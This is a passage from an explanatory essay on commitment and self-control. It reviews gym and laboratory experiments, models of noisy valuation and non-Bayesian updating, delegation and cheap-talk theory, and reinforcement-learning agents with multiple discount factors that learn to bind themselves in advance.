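Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, looked for such errors among 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest, who had averaged about seven visits in the previous four weeks. Each member chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if she went at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The second option never pays more than the first, so the usual reason for taking it would be to make oneself exercise. On a separate screen, she chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if she went 11 times or fewer. The researchers also offered about two-thirds of the members both choices with thresholds of 8 and 16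 visits. To encourage truthful answers, they picked one question from the whole survey at random and carried out the answer.

| Threshold | Took the contract to go at least this often | Took the contract to go less often than this | Share of those taking the first who also took the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 visits | 64% | 34% | 47% |
| 12 visits | 49% | 31% | 43% |
| 16 visits | 32% | 27% | 43% |

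A person might want help to exercise more, or conceivably less, but it makes little sense to want both at the same threshold. At 12 visits, about 21% of members took both contracts, compared with the 15% expected if the two choices were unrelated. Members who took one contract were therefore more likely to take the opposite one.

Carrera and colleagues explain this with noisy valuation. In their model, a member's impression of a contract is its true value to her multiplied by a random factor that averages 1, plus a term for how much she likes saying yes to offers or feels she should. Even though the errors average zero, they don't cancel out in yes-or-no choices. If only 5% of people want something and everybody answers wrongly 10% of the time, 14% will say yes.

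Noise can also create the positive correlation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each contract is really $20 worse than the certain payment for every member. Half the members judge contracts with errors that have a standard deviation of $80, and each has a 40% chance of accepting any given contract. The other half's errors have a standard deviation of only $10, and they accept about 2% of the time. Overall, 21% accept a given contract, but 38% of those who accept one also accept the other, because most of them come from the half with larger errors.

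Members probably did not misread the second offer as a repeat of the first. The screens underlined the difference, and members who expected to make many visits rated their chances of meeting the terms as better under the contract to go more and worse under the contract to go less. The same was true of those who took both. The contracts also did not appeal mainly to people who would meet the terms anyway. Members who expected to exceed the limit by two or four visits were nearly as likely as others to take the contract to go less. Excluding the few who failed attention or comprehension checks, or who chose to receive nothing instead of $20, reduced demand for that contract only from 31% to 30%.

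The members may still have had self-control problems. Carrera and colleagues measured those separately by asking what members would pay for a reward per visit. A member who expects to go eight times should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. If she values it at more, she presumably welcomes the extra visits it will lead her to make. By a cautious estimate, members valued each extra visit at $1.78 on top of the money they would collect. They also expected to go 11.5 times without any incentive, but those who received none went 7.2 times.

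There was probably a real conflict in this gym, but the contracts were a poor way to find it. Members whose premium for changing their behavior was one standard deviation higher were only about two percentage points more likely to take a contract to go more often. Taking that contract but not its opposite had no positive link to the premium.

The researchers also showed some members a graph of their past visits and told them that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. This made members more aware of their self-control problem and roughly tripled the premium, yet it reduced take-up of contracts to go more by eight percentage points. Declining a contract is reasonable when anyone who falls short loses $80. Among members who wanted the 12-visit contract and got it by lottery, 35% missed the target, although the contract raised their attendance by 3.5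 visits on average. Carrera and colleagues estimate that those who took it were each $18.69 worse off, judged by their long-run preferences.

Pressure to say yes could explain part of the overlap, and the experiment can't fully separate that pressure from noise. The results also come from one gym, and the researchers supplied the money. In the 33 earlier studies that Carrera and colleagues reviewed, take-up of contracts with penalties averaged 47% when researchers put up the money and 22% when participants risked their own. Only 17 of those studies mentioned explanations such as confusion or social pressure. Take-up of a single contract, without its mirror image for comparison, is therefore rather weak evidence of temptation.

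### A story that subjects preferred not to be offered

The laboratory evidence is better because the experimenter can observe what people do with an option they wanted to remove. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, tested whether resisting temptation takes effort, using 120 subjects at New York University.

Each subject wrote down a strange event from their own life, and an assistant picked the most entertaining story. The subjects then had to spend 45 minutes watching a four-digit number that changed every second. At five random moments, a prompt appeared on the screen for the latest number, and each correct answer earned $2. Anyone who read the story during the task was paid for only four of the five answers.

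Before the task, subjects ranked three menus: no access to the story, certain access to it, and a free choice during the task. Half the time, the computer gave them the free choice regardless of their ranking, so Toussaert could observe people who had wanted to avoid the choice but faced it anyway.

The most common ranking put no access first, free choice second and certain access last. Of the 120 subjects, 43 (36%) gave this ranking, compared with the 8% expected from random ranking. Toussaert also asked how many cents or extra minutes of work subjects would give to get an option they had ranked higher. Counting a refusal to give anything as indifference lowers the share to 23%. Only 2.5% ranked free choice equal to certain access, the ranking expected of people who were sure they would give in.

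The noisy controller would also produce the common ranking, since 1 > 0.76 > 0. But the subjects' predictions and choices count against mistakes as the explanation. All but one of the 43 predicted that another person with the same ranking would not read the story, and a correct prediction paid $2. Of the 27 who then faced the free choice, one read it. If they had slipped 24% of the time, we would expect six or seven to have read it.

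A much smaller risk of slipping is harder to rule out. The 43 subjects would pay an average of 14 cents to have no access to the story instead of a free choice about reading it. Subjects who read the story gave up at most $2, so avoiding a one-in-27 chance of reading it was worth up to about 7 cents. Toussaert estimated the expected loss from subjects' own stated chances of reading the story, and the average was close to what they would pay.

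The differences between subjects fit the fear of slipping less well. A person who fears a slip should pay more when a slip is more likely, but subjects who admitted some chance of reading the story would pay 13 cents, while those who thought it very unlikely would pay 15. Subjects who were at least somewhat curious about the story would pay 20 cents, against 7 cents for the rest, and this link with curiosity remained after Toussaert controlled for expectations. With 43 people, these patterns are only suggestive.

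Resisting the story may also have reduced subjects' attention to the task. Among those without access to the story, 52% answered all five prompts correctly, compared with 32% of those free to choose. The gap was about as large after adjusting for subjects' preferences, though only marginally significant. It appeared mainly among people for whom reading the story would have gone against their earlier plans or expectations. If lost attention is the whole problem, however, the problem is partly a limit on processing. Someone with unlimited attention could think about the story while watching the numbers, and would have no reason to pay to remove it.

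The two experiments are compatible. Toussaert's subjects ranked three simple menus for a task that began within the hour, while the gym members had to value a bet on four weeks of their own behavior, so the gym members' choices should be noisier. Menu rankings made outside the laboratory may also contain considerable noise. Carrera and colleagues report that in a later field study by Toussaert, only a third of the participants made choices fully consistent with any model of time inconsistency or costly self-control.

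### Being tempted to believe something

So far, a mistake has meant a random error. People can also make predictable mistakes and know that they will. *An Axiomatic Model of Non-Bayesian Updating* (Epstein, 2006) describes a person who anticipates that she will not revise her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining a prior belief with new evidence, and plans around this. The flood insurance example is based on this model.

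Suppose a flood would do $100,000 of damage to the homeowner's house and an insurance policy costs $2,000. At her sober estimate of 1%, the expected damage is $1,000, so the policy is a bad buy. After the flood in the next town, she is drawn toward the tempting estimate of 5% and settles on 3%, so she expects $3,000 of damage and buys the policy. By her sober estimate she has wasted $1,000, so beforehand she would have paid up to $1,000 to rule out the purchase.

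At a price of $4,000, she would not buy the policy, since it costs more than the $3,000 of damage she expects. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, on which Epstein builds, still gives a loss of $1,000, because she finds it unpleasant to turn down a policy that part of her values at $5,000. Her beliefs can therefore produce both forms of the lunch example, giving in and resisting with discomfort, although her goal is always to keep down her total spending on floods and insurance.

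*Non-Bayesian updating* (Epstein, Noor and Sandroni, 2008) extends the model to many periods. It allows people to give too much weight either to new data, as the homeowner does, or to their prior beliefs, like someone who dismisses a third flood in her own street.

Unlike random noise, this kind of bias does not average out. If three more towns flood, the homeowner may lean further towards 5%, so more of the evidence she misreads could increase her wish for commitment. A note to her later self would have been enough for the forgetful agent with noisy forecasts, but it may not help her, because she already knows what she decided before the flood. Information that leaves nothing to misread, such as a reliable risk figure for her own house, should help. Once both beliefs settle on that figure, she has no use for a commitment.

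### Observations that separate mistakes from temptation

Menu preferences can't distinguish the two, so we need other evidence. To see what would be informative, suppose three people choosing between A and B would each give up 0.24 to have B removed. The first makes noisy estimates. The second always resists B but finds resisting unpleasant. The third has an irresistible craving for B on 24% of days.

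| | Noisy estimates | Costly resistance | Occasional irresistible craving |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often she picks B | 24% | Never | 24% |
| What removing B is worth | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| The same, with four observations of each option instead of one | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| The same, if B is worth −2 instead of 0 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.72 |

We can identify the person who resists from her later choices, as in Toussaert's experiment, but those choices don't distinguish the first person from the third. Better information can distinguish them. A screen that shows each person the true values before she confirms her choice would protect the first person as effectively as removing B would, but it wouldn't help the other two.

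Making B worse is a less obvious test, and it pulls the explanations further apart. The first person's estimates reflect the change, so she almost stops choosing B and hardly needs protection. The second still resists, and finds it just as unpleasant, as long as B is no less tempting than before. The third gives in as often as before and loses three times as much each time. (If she could weigh the craving against the consequences, she would give in less often, and 0.72 would be too high.)

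Offering the opposite restriction, as Carrera and colleagues did, detects people who misjudge the restriction itself. It would not detect a planner who sensibly guards against an error-prone controller, because that planner would accept a contract to remove B but reject one to remove A.

Neither experiment varied the options in the ways the table describes. The closest was the graph of past visits, which lowered demand for the gym contracts, but it gave members information about themselves, not about what a visit was worth. Toussaert's design would need only a small change to do this. If reading the story forfeited three of the five payments instead of one, subjects who feared an accidental choice would be less likely to make one, because the better option would be more obvious. Subjects who wanted relief from resisting should pay about as much as before to have the story removed.

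## A planner that knows less than the system it supervises

The noisy controller needed supervision because it sometimes missed the better option, which the planner could identify. In a brain, a far-sighted system may instead supervise one that has better information about the body's current needs. Such a planner might restrict the other system because it can't check that information. Could a lack of information alone cause conflict between two controllers?

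### A rule that ties spending to work

Brocas and Carrillo (2008), in *The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization*, model a brain of this kind, combining a gap in information with other conflicts. Slides for an early version, which Brocas and Carrillo (2005) labelled preliminary, set out the assumptions. A person works and consumes in each of two periods. Her far-sighted system, the planner, cares about both:

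[θ₁ · u(c₁) − n₁] + [θ₂ · u(c₂) − n₂]

Here c is consumption, n is work, and θ is how strongly she values consumption in that period. The function u rises with consumption, but more and more slowly. In each period a doer chooses c and n, caring only about that period's bracket. The doer knows the current θ, while the planner knows only how likely each value is. One unit of work pays for one unit of consumption, and savings earn interest.

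The planner can impose any restriction on the doer's choices and is limited only by what it doesn't know. Interfering does not itself reduce the planner's utility, whereas the long-run self in Fudenberg and Levine's model loses utility whenever it interferes.

If the planner knew θ₁, it would impose the combination of work and consumption it preferred. Money earned early collects interest, so it would demand as much work as possible in the first period, and it would allow more consumption when θ₁ was higher. The doer's preferences would not affect the outcome, even though it ignores the second period and would rather borrow, spend and do no work.

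An ignorant planner can't give such an order. If it allowed extra consumption only when desire was strong, the doer would always act as if desire were strong. An example with invented numbers shows what the planner can do instead. Let u(c) = 2√c, the interest rate 10% and the most work possible 200, and let θ be either 11 or 14.3 with equal probability. The planner's best choices in the first period are:

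| | Mild desire (θ = 11) | Strong desire (θ = 14.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Planner knows θ | Work 200, consume 100 | Work 200, consume 169 |
| Only the doer knows θ | Work 178, consume 121 | Work 200, consume 144 |

In the second row, the planner offers two packages and lets the doer pick. The larger one has 23 more units of consumption and 22 more of work. If the doer's desire is mild, it finds the two equally good and may as well take the smaller one. If its desire is strong, it prefers the larger. Because the doer dislikes work, its choice now reveals how strong its desire is. In a working-paper version, Brocas and Carrillo (2006) sum up the rule as "work more today if you want to consume more today".

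On average, this leaves the planner worse off than if it knew θ, by the equivalent of 2.2 units of work. Ordering a single package regardless of desire would be slightly worse, with a loss of 2.5.

The person also saves less in the first period, 56.5 on average instead of 65.5. An observer might conclude that she discounts the future, although the planner weights both periods equally. Brocas and Carrillo thus derive impatience from the conflict instead of assuming it. In an article for VoxEU, an economics website, they say that their approach yields a positive discount rate, impatience that declines with delay, and different discount rates for different activities. Gabaix and Laibson's agents also looked impatient without discounting, but those agents had only one set of aims.

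In the second period, the planner and the doer no longer have conflicting horizons. No later period remains, so the doer's bracket is everything the planner can still affect. The planner therefore sets no restriction beyond the budget, even though it still doesn't know θ₂.

Unlike in the driver's case, more information would not end the disagreement in the first period. A planner that learned θ₁ would stop offering a choice and issue an exact order. Without that information, the planner is more permissive, because it can use what the doer knows only by giving the doer some freedom.

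Brocas and Carrillo also consider a variant in which salient incentives or biased motivations draw the doer too strongly to consumption. The best rule then caps consumption instead of tying it to work, which they paraphrase as "consume what you want, just don't abuse".

The model has limited support from neuroscience. The 2005 slides cite evidence for a conflict between short-sighted and far-sighted systems, and for limited access between parts of the brain. They describe the hierarchy, and the assumption that the short-sighted system has the private information, as modelling choices that no evidence yet supports. *From dual systems to dual function* examines accumulating evidence against dividing the mind into two systems. The model is best read as showing what would follow if a brain were organised this way.

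### Different knowledge, one payoff

Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed a separate economic theory for decision-makers who differ only in what they know. Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a *team* as decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may act on different information.

Controllers on a team share one reward, so neither gains by misleading the other. Suppose one has information about how hungry the body is and another sets how much to serve. If the first reports the hunger accurately and the second relies on the report, the second serves the portion that is best under the shared reward, and a false report could not lead to a better one.

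A planner also gains nothing by restricting a better-informed controller that shares its payoff, just as Gabaix and Laibson's agents gained nothing by binding their later selves. The exception is a noisy controller, which may fail to use its information.

Ignoring noise, if a planner restricts a system that knows more than it does, the restriction is quite good evidence of competing interests. A planner that knows more than the system might restrict it only to prevent an error.

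### How a small bias spoils communication

Now suppose the informed controller wants a slightly larger portion than the planner does. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a better-informed sender, here the controller, who reports to a receiver, here the planner, whose action affects them both. In the paper's best-known example, the state, here hunger, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The planner's ideal portion equals hunger, the controller's ideal is higher by a bias b, and each loses the square of the distance between the actual portion and its own ideal.

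At b = 0, the planner and the controller form a team, and the controller can report its hunger exactly. At b = 0.1, exact reports don't work, because a controller with hunger 0.5 would report 0.6 if the planner took reports at face value. If the planner subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, the controller would add more.

A vaguer report can still be credible. Crawford and Sobel show that the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals the state lies in. With b = 0.1, the controller can credibly report whether hunger is below or above 0.3. The planner responds with the middle of the reported interval, so it serves 0.15 or 0.65. When hunger is 0.3, the controller wants 0.4, which is equally far from both portions. It prefers the smaller portion when hunger is lower than that and the larger portion when hunger is higher, so it has no reason to misreport.

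The same condition must hold at every boundary. If hunger is at the boundary a, with an interval of length w below it and one of length w′ above, the planner's two responses are a − w/2 and a + w′/2. The controller's ideal, a + b, must be halfway between them:

a + b = a + (w′ − w)/4, so w′ = w + 4b

Each interval is therefore longer than the one below it by 4b. With N intervals, these additions come to 2N(N − 1)b, which must be less than 1 for everything to fit:

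- At b = 0.05, three intervals need 0.6 and four would need 1.2, so at most three distinguishable messages survive.
- At b = 0.1, two need 0.4 and three would need 1.2, so at most two survive.
- At b = 0.25, even two would need the whole range, so from there on no message is informative.

The loss is large for such small biases. At b = 0.01, the controller can send at most seven distinguishable messages, and the planner's average loss is about 0.0033. If the planner let the controller choose the portion, every portion would be too large by 0.01, and the loss would be 0.0001.

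### Freedom up to a limit

The planner can do better by letting the controller choose from a restricted set of portions. Anesi and Seidmann (2011), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, point out that this is equivalent to the message game, except that the receiver commits in advance to how it will respond to each message.

Bengt Holmström showed that, in the example with hunger, the best set allows everything up to a cap. To find the cap, call it k. When hunger is below k − b, the controller takes its own ideal, and moving the cap slightly has no effect. When hunger is above k − b, the controller takes k. The cap should therefore equal the planner's ideal portion averaged over those hungrier states, which run from k − b to 1:

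k = (k − b + 1)/2, so k = 1 − b

At b = 0.1, the planner allows every portion up to 0.9. The controller takes 0.1 more than the planner would like until hunger reaches 0.8, and then takes 0.9 at all higher levels of hunger. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives a general condition for the cap that reduces to this formula when b is below 1/2. For larger biases, the planner does best to fix the portion at 0.5.

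A floor would not help because the controller never takes too little below the cap. Banning a range in the middle would make things worse. If the planner removed all portions between 0.4 and 0.6, a controller that wanted something in between would take whichever end was nearer. Its portions would still be too large by b on average, and they would match hunger less closely.

The table gives the planner's average loss under three arrangements.

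| Bias b | Most messages | Loss when the planner decides from messages | Best cap | Loss with the cap | Loss with no restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unlimited | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.95 | 0.0023 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.0100 |
| 0.25 | 1 (no information) | 0.0833 | 0.75 | 0.0417 | 0.0625 |

At b = 0 the cap is 1, the largest portion either of them would ever choose, so it rules nothing out. The planner is as ignorant in that row as in the others. A difference in information alone therefore doesn't create a conflict of interest or a reason to commit.

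Any positive bias means the planner can gain by restricting the controller, but the gain may be tiny. The loss is b² with no restriction and b² − 4b³/3 with the best cap, so the cap reduces the loss by 4b³/3. Halving the bias cuts this gain to an eighth. If enforcing a cap reduced the planner's payoff by 0.001, the planner would be better off without one for biases below about 0.09.

This relationship depends on the state varying smoothly. Anesi and Seidmann study the same problem with a limited number of equally likely, evenly spaced states, and find that the best set then leaves out some portions in the middle as well as at the top. Suppose that hunger can only be 0 or 1, that b = 0.2, and that the planner allows only portions of 0 and 1. When hunger is 0, the controller would like 0.2, but it chooses 0 because 0 is closer to that than 1 is. When hunger is 1, it chooses 1, so it does what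 the planner wants in both cases. With eleven hunger levels, 0.1 apart, allowing only the portions that match those levels works for any bias below 0.05. In these examples a small bias still makes the restriction useful, but the restriction removes the whole loss.

They also find that the planner can prefer a controller that cannot tell some states apart, and that the controller itself may be better off that way, whereas in a team knowing more could not hurt.

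A planner with poor access to the controller may not know how biased the controller is. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* shows that a single cap can still be the best rule if the planner's utility is sufficiently concave, which roughly means that large errors hurt the planner disproportionately. *Optimal Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek) allows the bias to vary with the state and finds that the best set of permitted actions is a single interval when the two sides' preferences are similar enough.

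Caps also appear in a model of mental effort. In *Resource Allocation in the Brain*, Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo suppose that several brain systems perform different tasks and compete for limited resources. Each system privately knows how much its own task requires, and the coordinator's best policy is to cap what each can take. Competition is essential here too, because a system that valued all the tasks as the coordinator does would have no reason to exaggerate its needs.

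### When the controller must make an effort to learn

One result seems to show that a planner would restrict even an unbiased controller. The controller so far has known the state without effort, but Ball and Gao study one that must work to learn it. They describe earlier work by Dezsö Szalay in which the controller and the planner have identical preferences over decisions. The planner may still ban the middle options, because a controller that can't fall back on a safe compromise has more to gain from learning the state.

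In a simplified version with invented numbers, let b = 0 and suppose that measuring hunger takes effort equivalent to a loss of 0.1. A controller that doesn't measure it serves 0.5 every time and loses 0.083 on average. Measuring would save only 0.083, which is less than the effort, so the controller doesn't measure. Now suppose the planner bans all portions between 0.3 and 0.7. Without measuring, the controller must serve 0.3 or 0.7 and loses 0.123 on average. With measuring, it loses only 0.005. The saving of 0.118 exceeds the effort, so the controller measures.

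The planner's loss falls from 0.083 to 0.005, but only because the planner ignores the controller's effort. With effort included, the controller's total loss rises from 0.083 to 0.105. The two agree about portions but not about whether measuring is worthwhile. A planner that counted the effort as its own would leave the middle options alone, so this result doesn't contradict the finding on information.

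Whether the planner should count the effort of measuring depends on what the planner represents. If measuring takes energy or attention from the whole animal, both controllers have reason to count it. Ball and Gao's planner is a separate party, such as a chief executive delegating to a manager, and can reasonably leave it out.

For some levels of difficulty, Ball and Gao's planner even prefers a slightly biased controller to an unbiased one. If the controller were unbiased, it and the planner would fall back on the same portion, so banning that portion would hurt them equally whenever the controller failed to learn the state. A biased controller would fall back on a larger portion, and banning that one would hurt the planner less than the controller.

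### Controllers that can't explain themselves

Team theory shows that honest reporting is safe when the payoff is shared, but it doesn't guarantee that a controller has the relevant information to report. For the main road, the driver's model-free controller stores only a value of 9, so it can report that value but not that it comes from trips made before the roadworks.

Members of a team that can't communicate may do badly even when their interests don't conflict. Suppose one controller in a walking robot sets its speed and can detect ice, while another sets the length of its stride and can't. The robot earns 10 if it goes fast with long strides on dry ground or slowly with short strides on ice, and nothing otherwise. The ground is icy 40% of the time. If the controllers could share the ice reading, the robot would always earn 10. Since they can't, their best policy is always to go fast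 with long strides, which earns 6 on average.

The controllers may not even manage that. If the robot always takes short strides and goes slowly, it earns 4. Changing only the stride would earn nothing, and changing only the speed would gain nothing. The controllers are stuck, although they share a reward function and neither is making an error it could correct by itself.

Disabling the short stride would now raise the average from 4 to 6, because the speed controller could then do better by going fast. This looks like temptation by the test of menu choice, but a signal with two values, one for ice and one for dry ground, would help more. Once the controllers used it, the robot would earn 10 every time, and disabling the short stride would lower the average to 6.

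## Learners with several discount rates that bind themselves in advance

The walking robot needed only a signal about ice, because its two controllers valued every outcome the same way. A signal would not help two controllers that know the same facts but weigh delay differently. Suppose both controllers know that the agent can have a reward of 5 now or 10 in three steps, but one has a discount factor of 0.9 and the other has 0.5. The agent acts on the average of their values.

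| | Value at 0.9 | Value at 0.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the moment of choice: 5 now | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| At the moment of choice: 10 in three steps | 7.29 | 1.25 | 4.27 |
| Three steps earlier: 5 in three steps | 3.65 | 0.63 | 2.14 |
| Three steps earlier: 10 in six steps | 5.31 | 0.16 | 2.74 |

When the choice arrives, the agent takes the reward of 5. Three steps earlier, the later reward has the higher average value, so the agent would bind itself to wait if it could.

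Each controller is consistent over time. The patient one prefers the 10 and the impatient one prefers the 5, both at the moment of choice and three steps earlier. Only the sizes of their preferences change. At the moment of choice, waiting gains 2.29 by the patient controller's values and loses 3.75 by the impatient controller's. Three steps earlier, the gain is 1.67 and the loss is only 0.47, because the impatient controller's discount factor of 0.5 shrinks its values eightfold over three steps.

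This is a conflict of interest because the controllers target different quantities. Even with perfect knowledge they would disagree, and the patient one would still gain from having the 5 removed.

### Many learners in one agent

Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009) describe an agent they built on this principle in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*. It contains far more than two model-free controllers, which they call µAgents. Every controller receives the same rewards, but each has its own discount factor, between 0 and 1, and its own table of stored values. The agent pools the controllers' values to choose an action.

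They wanted to explain why people and animals discount hyperbolically when temporal-difference learning naturally produces a constant discount factor. If the discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a reward t steps away is:

∫₀¹ γᵗ dγ = 1 / (1 + t)

This is the hyperbolic curve that Gabaix and Laibson's agents produced from noisy forecasts, but here every forecast can be exact. The impatient controllers cause the early drop. After ten steps, a controller with a discount factor of 0.5 weights the reward by about 0.001, while one with a factor of 0.99 weights it by 0.90. Nearly all the remaining value comes from patient controllers, so further delay reduces the average slowly.

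Hyperbolic discounting depends on the separate tables. If the controllers shared one table, the average value one step before a reward of 1 would be 1/2. Because the table would not record which controllers had contributed to that average, each further step back would halve the value again, leaving 1/8 instead of 1/4 three steps before the reward. In the 2009 simulations, a shared table produced ordinary exponential discounting over a chain of states, while separate tables produced hyperbolic discounting.

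### Learning to give up an option

Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2010), in *A reinforcement learning model of precommitment in decision making*, then gave such an agent the chance to commit. The agent starts at a fork. One branch leads, after 100 steps, to a choice between a reward of 10 one step later and a reward of 50 fifty steps later. The other branch also takes 100 steps, but then offers only the 50. The agent had 1,000 controllers and picked each option with a probability proportional to its average value.

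After learning, the agent took the smaller reward 5.2 times as often as the larger one when it could choose between them. But at the fork, it took the binding branch 2.3 times as often as the open one.

The hyperbolic formula gives almost the same results. At the choice, the smaller reward is worth 10/2 = 5 and the larger one 50/51 = 0.98, so the smaller is worth 5.1 times as much. At the fork, the binding branch is worth 50/151 = 0.33. The open branch leads to the smaller reward about 84% of the time, so it is worth 0.84 × 10/102 + 0.16 × 50/151, or about 0.14, which makes the binding branch worth 2.4 times as much.

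Only 32 of the 1,000 controllers favor waiting. A controller prefers the larger reward only if 50γ⁵⁰ is more than 10γ, which requires a discount factor above 0.968. If the agent counted one vote per controller, it would take the smaller reward and would never bind itself, however early the offer came, because no controller ever changes its ranking. The agent binds itself because it adds up the controllers' values, and another 100 steps of discounting shrinks the impatient majority's values to almost zero.

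The agent also doesn't need to foresee a lapse. Each controller learns the value of what the whole agent actually does, as Sarsa does in the cliff-walking task, so leaving the choice open acquires a low value through experience. This would not happen if each controller's update rule used the maximum over its own action values. In the two-controller example, the patient controller would then value the open choice as if the agent would wait, which gives 5.31, the same as binding. The impatient controller would value it at 0.63. The average would be 2.97, compared with 2.74 for binding, so the agent would leave the choice open and then take the 5, as a naive hyperbolic discounter would.

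Pigeons behave somewhat like the simulated agent. In experiments from the 1970s by Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green and by George Ainslie, some pigeons that preferred a smaller, sooner reward still switched off that option beforehand. They did so more often when the choice was further away in time, and the model reproduces this.

Three other models of hyperbolic discounting failed the same test. Each stores only one value per state. If the agent prefers the smaller reward, the state where it can choose has a higher value than the state where it must wait. Discounting both values over the same delay leaves them in the same order, so the agent never prefers the binding branch. With many value tables, two states can have similar averages from very different values, and the same delay can then reverse their order. A later paper, *Discounting of reward sequences*, reports that a minor change lets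 one of the three models precommit too, so an animal that binds itself doesn't prove that it uses many discount rates.

In the many-controller model, whether the agent commits can depend on very few of its controllers. Under one set of conditions, an agent with 1,000 controllers bound itself and an agent with 100 did not, although their average discount curves looked nearly identical. Raising the most patient controller's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 made the smaller agent bind itself too. A reward 500 steps away keeps 61% of its weight at 0.999 but less than 1% at 0.99, so a single very patient controller can dominate the average at long delays.

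The model also predicts that steep discounters will be especially willing to bind themselves if the offer comes early enough, and less willing if it comes late. When both rewards are far off, they seem about equally distant to steep discounters, who therefore prefer the larger one. Some evidence from people supports this prediction. Crockett, Braams and colleagues (2013), in *Restricting Temptations*, found that precommitment helped people obtain large delayed rewards more than willpower did, particularly if they were impulsive. In *Metacognitive deficits are associated with lower sensitivity to preference reversals*, non-smokers were more willing to commit when they were more likely to reverse their choice 28 days later, while smokers were less sensitive to that risk. Both results would fit any account in which people discount hyperbolically and partly anticipate it, so they don't favor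 a population of learners over other explanations.

### How small a difference is enough?

A controller choosing between a reward of 5 now and 10 in three steps is indifferent when 10γ³ = 5, which gives a discount factor γ of about 0.794. Two controllers with factors of 0.80 and 0.79 therefore disagree, but only slightly. The first prefers to wait, because it values the later reward at 5.12, and the second prefers to take 5 now, because it values the later reward at 4.93.

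A disagreement of this kind doesn't always lead to a reversal. With 0.80 and 0.79, the average favors waiting at the moment of choice and at every earlier moment, so the agent simply waits and has no use for a commitment. For the agent to reverse, the impatient controller's loss from waiting must be larger than the patient controller's gain when the choice arrives. The agent would then bind itself if the offer came T steps earlier, where

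(γ₁ / γ₂)ᵀ > loss / gain

and γ₁ is the larger discount factor. With 0.9 and 0.5, the condition is 1.8ᵀ > 3.75/2.29 = 1.64, so one step is enough. With 0.795 and 0.79, the loss is 0.070 and the gain is 0.025, and the offer would have to come 165 steps ahead. At that distance both rewards have lost all but a 10⁻¹⁶th of their weight, so the agent would gain practically nothing by binding itself.

The same gap of 0.01 matters much more between patient controllers. Lowering the discount factor from 0.80 to 0.79 shortens the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), from 5 steps to 4.8, but lowering it from 0.99 to 0.98 shortens it from 100 steps to 50. Suppose the agent can have 1 now or 3.5 in 100 steps. The controller with 0.99 values the later reward at 1.28 and the one with 0.98 values it at 0.46. The average is 0.87, so the agent takes the 1. It would bind itself to wait for the 3.5 if it could do so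 at least 64 steps before the choice. Binding itself 150 steps before raises the average value from 0.135 to 0.153, or 13%.

Two controllers with different discount factors will rank some pair of rewards in opposite orders, however small the difference. But a large difference doesn't guarantee disagreement about a given choice. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that can take 10 at once or follow a path that yields nothing at first, then 50, then a loss of 50. The path is worth 50γ − 50γ², which is more than 10 only for discount factors between about 0.276 and 0.724. Controllers with factors of 0.27 and 0.28 therefore disagree, because only the second is in that range. Controllers with factors of 0.1 and 0.9 both take the 10, the first because it discounts the 50 too heavily and the second because it gives the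 loss nearly as much weight as the gain.

### Several discount factors as guesses about one risk

An agent can combine several discount factors without having competing interests. If it discounts rewards only because it might not survive to collect them, its discount factor is its chance of surviving each step. An agent that doesn't know how dangerous its surroundings are should average over the possibilities. The biologist Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that this averaging, too, can produce hyperbolic discounting. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues applied the idea to deep reinforcement learning in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019).

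If an agent faces a constant danger at rate λ, its chance of surviving t steps is e^(−λt), or γᵗ with γ = e^(−λ). If the agent is unsure of λ and believes it follows an exponential distribution with mean k, its chance of surviving t steps is 1/(1 + kt).

The table of averages at the start of this section can describe such an agent. Let 0.9 and 0.5 be two equally likely guesses about its chance of surviving each step. If it can have 5 now or 10 in three steps, it takes the 5, because the delayed 10 is worth only 4.27 now. If both rewards are three steps further away, it prefers the 10. So far, its choices match those of the agent with two controllers.

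The difference appears after three steps, because surviving them is evidence that the surroundings are safe. The probability that the 0.9 guess is right rises from 0.5 to 0.729/(0.729 + 0.125), or about 0.85. Waiting is now worth 0.85 × 7.29 + 0.15 × 1.25, or about 6.4, so the agent still waits and has no reason to bind itself. In Kurth-Nelson and Redish's model, the agent reverses its choice because the controllers keep equal weights however long it survives.

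A person who today prefers 5 now to 10 in three steps, but 10 in six steps to 5 in three, could be reasoning correctly about an unknown risk. That explanation would be less plausible if the person first chose the later 10, then switched to the 5 as both rewards approached, with no bad news in between. Many discounting experiments only compare choices made at one time, so they don't test for this switch.

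Fedus and colleagues trained value functions with different discount factors and combined them to approximate hyperbolic discounting. In a small test, an agent had to choose among paths with larger rewards further away, under a danger that changed from episode to episode. The combination estimated the paths' values with a mean squared error of 0.002, while the single discount factors they tried had errors of 0.566 or more. This advantage depended on assuming the correct distribution of danger. When they drew the danger from a different distribution, the combination's error was 0.235, hardly better than the 0.266 of the best single factor.

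On Atari games, an agent that learned over many horizons and acted on the hyperbolic combination outperformed a strong standard agent in 14 of 19 games. A second version, which learned over the same horizons but acted on only one of them, did nearly as well. Most of the benefit here therefore came from learning to predict at several horizons, which seems to have given the network a better internal description of the game. In the second version, the other discount factors were not used to choose actions, so disagreement among them could not make the agent abandon a plan.

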